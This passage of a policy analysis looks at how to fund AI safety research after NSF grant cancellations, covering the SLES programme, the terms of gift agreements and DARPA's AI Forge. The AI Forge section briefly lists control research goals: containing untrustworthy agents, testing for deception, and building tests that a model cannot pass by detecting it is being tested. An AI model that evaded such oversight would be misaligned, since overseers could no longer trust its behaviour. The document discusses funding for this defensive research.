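The researchers' biggest win came in May 2026, when a federal appeals court ordered NSF and two other agencies to restore about $324 million in grants to University of California researchers. The law firm Feldesman's summary, *Ninth Circuit Orders Reinstatement of Federal Research Grants* (2026), explains that the agencies had probably violated the First Amendment by ending grants because of the views the grants seemed to express. The ruling upheld a preliminary order from June 2025, so it doesn't settle the case.

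AI safety researchers could use the same argument if an administration cancelled their grants because it disliked their opinions about AI risk. They would probably lose if NSF decided to spend less on safety and more on quantum computing. The court distinguished suppressing a viewpoint from enforcing neutral limits on what a programme funds.

The physics teachers' lawsuit has moved slowly. The plaintiffs sued in June 2025, and in September the judge refused to stop the terminations while the case continued. She allowed part of the suit to go ahead in March 2026, 280 days after the filing, and few professors can pay a doctoral student for that long without a grant.

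Researchers also have to pick the right court. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2025, anyone enforcing a grant as a contract has had to go to the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the government. Ordinary federal courts can still hear claims that an agency acted illegally or unconstitutionally. Neither option helps a donor much, because the university holds the grant from NSF and the donor has only its memorandum.

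### What happened to SLES

The subjects NSF targeted in 2025 have little to do with self-driving cars or power systems, so most SLES teams probably had some protection. But the administration also held back money from whole universities. In August 2025 a judge ordered NSF to restore grants it had suspended at UCLA, according to Steptoe's *In Suit Brought by UCLA Faculty*. Steptoe says the administration was using research money partly to pressure universities to change their policies on diversity and antisemitism.

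UCLA leads one of the two generative AI projects in the first SLES round. NSF may therefore have interrupted one of the projects most relevant to alignment, for reasons unrelated to AI. It is unclear whether NSF interrupted this project, or whether it ended or delayed any other SLES award. Open Philanthropy could find out by asking the investigators or comparing the SLES award numbers with the grants NSF terminated or suspended.

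NSF has since archived SLES, and the programme page lists no successor. That alone doesn't mean NSF lost interest, since the last SLES deadline passed in January 2024 and agencies routinely archive old calls. But NSF has changed how it describes its AI research, which it now presents under the heading "Super Intelligence" and links to American leadership and economic competitiveness.

### What a gift agreement can secure

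A donor to a programme like SLES would ideally want the right to pay in instalments, plenty of warning before the agency cancels the programme, and a refund of its unspent money if that happens. The refund is the hardest to get because NSF treats donations as unconditional.

The 90 days' notice in NSF's template gives a donor time to cancel its next payment, but a professor would need longer to replace three years of funding.

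Instalments are more promising, because they don't require NSF to promise anything. Suppose a programme pays for research over four years, and at the start of each year after the first there is a 10% chance that the agency ends it. The expected share of the money that reaches the research is:

(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) ÷ 4 = 86%

If there is a 10% chance each year that the government's priorities change, a donor that paid $5 million at the start would lose about $700,000 of it to other uses, on average. A donor that paid $1.25 million a year could keep whatever it hadn't yet paid and spend it on direct grants. The 10% is a guess, and the real risk depends on the subject, the university and the year.

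Instalments protect the donor better than the researchers. If NSF can't count on the later payments, it may offer shorter grants or fund fewer teams, and a team whose grant ends early still has to stop work. A donor could hold back part of its gift as a reserve to keep those teams working. At the illustrative rates used earlier, the largest Foundation award in SLES left about $172,000 a year for research. A foundation paying 10% overheads could replace that for about $189,000 a year, so a $1 million reserve would fund five such teams for a year.

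The donor could also pay universities separately, as Amazon appears to have done in its partnership with NSF. The donor's share would then continue if NSF withdrew.

It is also unclear what terms Open Philanthropy secured for SLES. The solicitation doesn't say what would happen to unspent money. Open Philanthropy or NSF could publish their agreement. Anyone else could request it under the Freedom of Information Act, which is how the campaign group Democracy Forward obtained the records of the grant terminations.

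### AI Forge

While NSF was losing staff and cancelling grants, the government took up several subjects that safety donors had been funding. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a programme, which became AI Forge, to advance interpretability, control and adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberate attacks). The plan put DARPA in charge, working with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that works on AI testing and standards.

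In January 2026 the agencies held a workshop with eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence bodies. They then published DARPA's *AI Forge*, a guide for researchers with 15 challenges, five in each area. They plan to update it every six months. The guide credits the workshop, the Action Plan and conversations with the people who wrote the plan. It doesn't mention SLES, so it doesn't support the idea that SLES led the government to take up these subjects.

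The table compares AI Forge's areas with the earlier calls from NSF and Open Philanthropy.

| AI Forge area | Examples of its challenges | SLES, 2023 | Open Philanthropy's call, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Finding what causes a model's decisions; tracing a late failure to an early mistake | Invited but not required | Practical uses among its favourites |
| Control | Containing AI agents that may be untrustworthy; testing for deception | Invited monitoring | Among its favourites |
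| Adversarial robustness | Surviving poisoned training data; resisting attackers that adapt | Excluded security research | Its largest group of favourites |

AI Forge is therefore much closer to Open Philanthropy's call than SLES was, although no philanthropy appears among its sponsors. The control challenges cover systems that learn a goal their developers didn't intend. One is to develop secure containers for AI agents, on the assumption that the agent inside may not be trustworthy. Another is to develop tests that a model can't pass just by detecting that it is being tested, and ways to estimate the risk of rare but catastrophic failures.

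But the government wants this research for a different reason. NSF describes AI Forge as a way to make AI breakthroughs for national security and to speed up the use of AI by companies and federal agencies. DARPA wants methods for steering an AI agent while it works "without degrading mission performance". In its challenge on systems that keep learning after deployment, DARPA takes the position that the benefits outweigh the risks, which many safety researchers would treat as a question to investigate.

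### How AI Forge chooses and pays for projects

Riverside Research, a non-profit, administers the programme, and a governing council chooses the projects. GovSignals, which runs the programme's website, explains the process in *About AI Forge*. Each university may submit one summary per cycle, of up to five pages and on a single challenge. The council invites some teams to a "Pitch Day" and picks the winners, who demonstrate their results after 12 months. New calls should come about every six months.

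In its request for information to universities, DARPA anticipated several awards a year, usually between $750,000 and $3 million. The first cycle's limit was $1.5 million, including overheads but not computing, which applicants estimate separately. Access to computing and frontier models could be worth a lot to these teams. Ellen Zegura, then the acting head of NSF's computer science directorate, told an NSF meeting in early 2026 that the best computing would be too expensive for the agency.

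GovSignals lists 129 participating institutions but no active projects yet. If all 129 applied in a cycle and ten won, the success rate would be about 8%, close to the Alignment Project's.

Only US universities and military academies can apply to AI Forge, and the lead researcher must be a US citizen or permanent resident. Other foreign researchers can join a team if they get government approval before Pitch Day. Independent alignment groups can't lead a project, but a university can pay outside partners with Riverside's permission. Teams should release their results under a permissive open-source licence, so other safety researchers could use them.

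### Who pays, and whether donors can join

GovSignals names only government bodies as sponsors, including DARPA, NSF, CAISI, the armed services and intelligence agencies. NSF says a forum of universities, companies and government bodies will "identify, fund, and manage" the research, which suggests that companies may contribute too. That description doesn't mention philanthropies. A donor could give NSF an unrestricted gift and hope that some of it reached AI Forge, but the donor would have even less influence than the SLES donors had, because the agencies and companies have already agreed on the challenges.

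NSF still wants private money for other AI programmes. In August 2026 it announced a $100 million programme for up to ten regional computing hubs and invited philanthropies, companies and state governments to contribute. The hubs will give scientists access to AI and computing, so a safety donor would have little reason to contribute unless it could reserve some of that computing for safety research.

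### Does public funding make private money unnecessary?

AI Forge weakens the case for another gift like the one to SLES. In 2023 Open Philanthropy could reasonably hope that $5 million would persuade NSF to fund research it would otherwise have neglected. A gift for interpretability or control in 2026 would be less likely to bring in new public money, because the government has already decided to fund both. Under the earlier break-even test, the agency route can't beat a direct grant unless the gift brings in extra public money.

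Philanthropies still have reason to fund these subjects, because AI Forge can add to private funding but is too small to replace it. Even 20 awards a year, each at the first cycle's limit, would cost $30 million, about 3% of what Coefficient expected to commit to AI safety in 2026.

A donor could also fund the people and questions that AI Forge leaves out. Applicants to the Alignment Project came from 42 countries, and most of them couldn't lead an AI Forge project. Economists and cognitive scientists may find little that suits them in the 15 challenges, and NSF is closing the directorate that funds their fields.

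The choice of research questions may matter even more. DARPA tells AI companies that the programme will let them help shape how the next generation of AI systems is verified. Benkler objected to something similar in Amazon's partnership with NSF, though here the companies helped write the research agenda openly. A philanthropy with no AI products or weapons to deploy could pay researchers to ask whether some systems should keep learning after release, or whether a military agency should use them at all.

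Politics could also change again. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and Zoe Lofgren, who will probably lead the House science committee, plans to investigate NSF, according to The Planetary Society's *The Space Advocate Newsletter, November 2026* (2026). AI Forge came from one president's plan, and his successor might expand it, redirect it or let it end. If the government stopped paying for control research, a philanthropy that had ended its own grants because of that funding would need time to find researchers again.

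To reduce that risk without giving the government any money, a donor could wait for the first AI Forge demonstrations and then offer the best teams longer grants. At the same illustrative rates, about $570,000 would fund a team the size of an SLES Foundation project for three more years.
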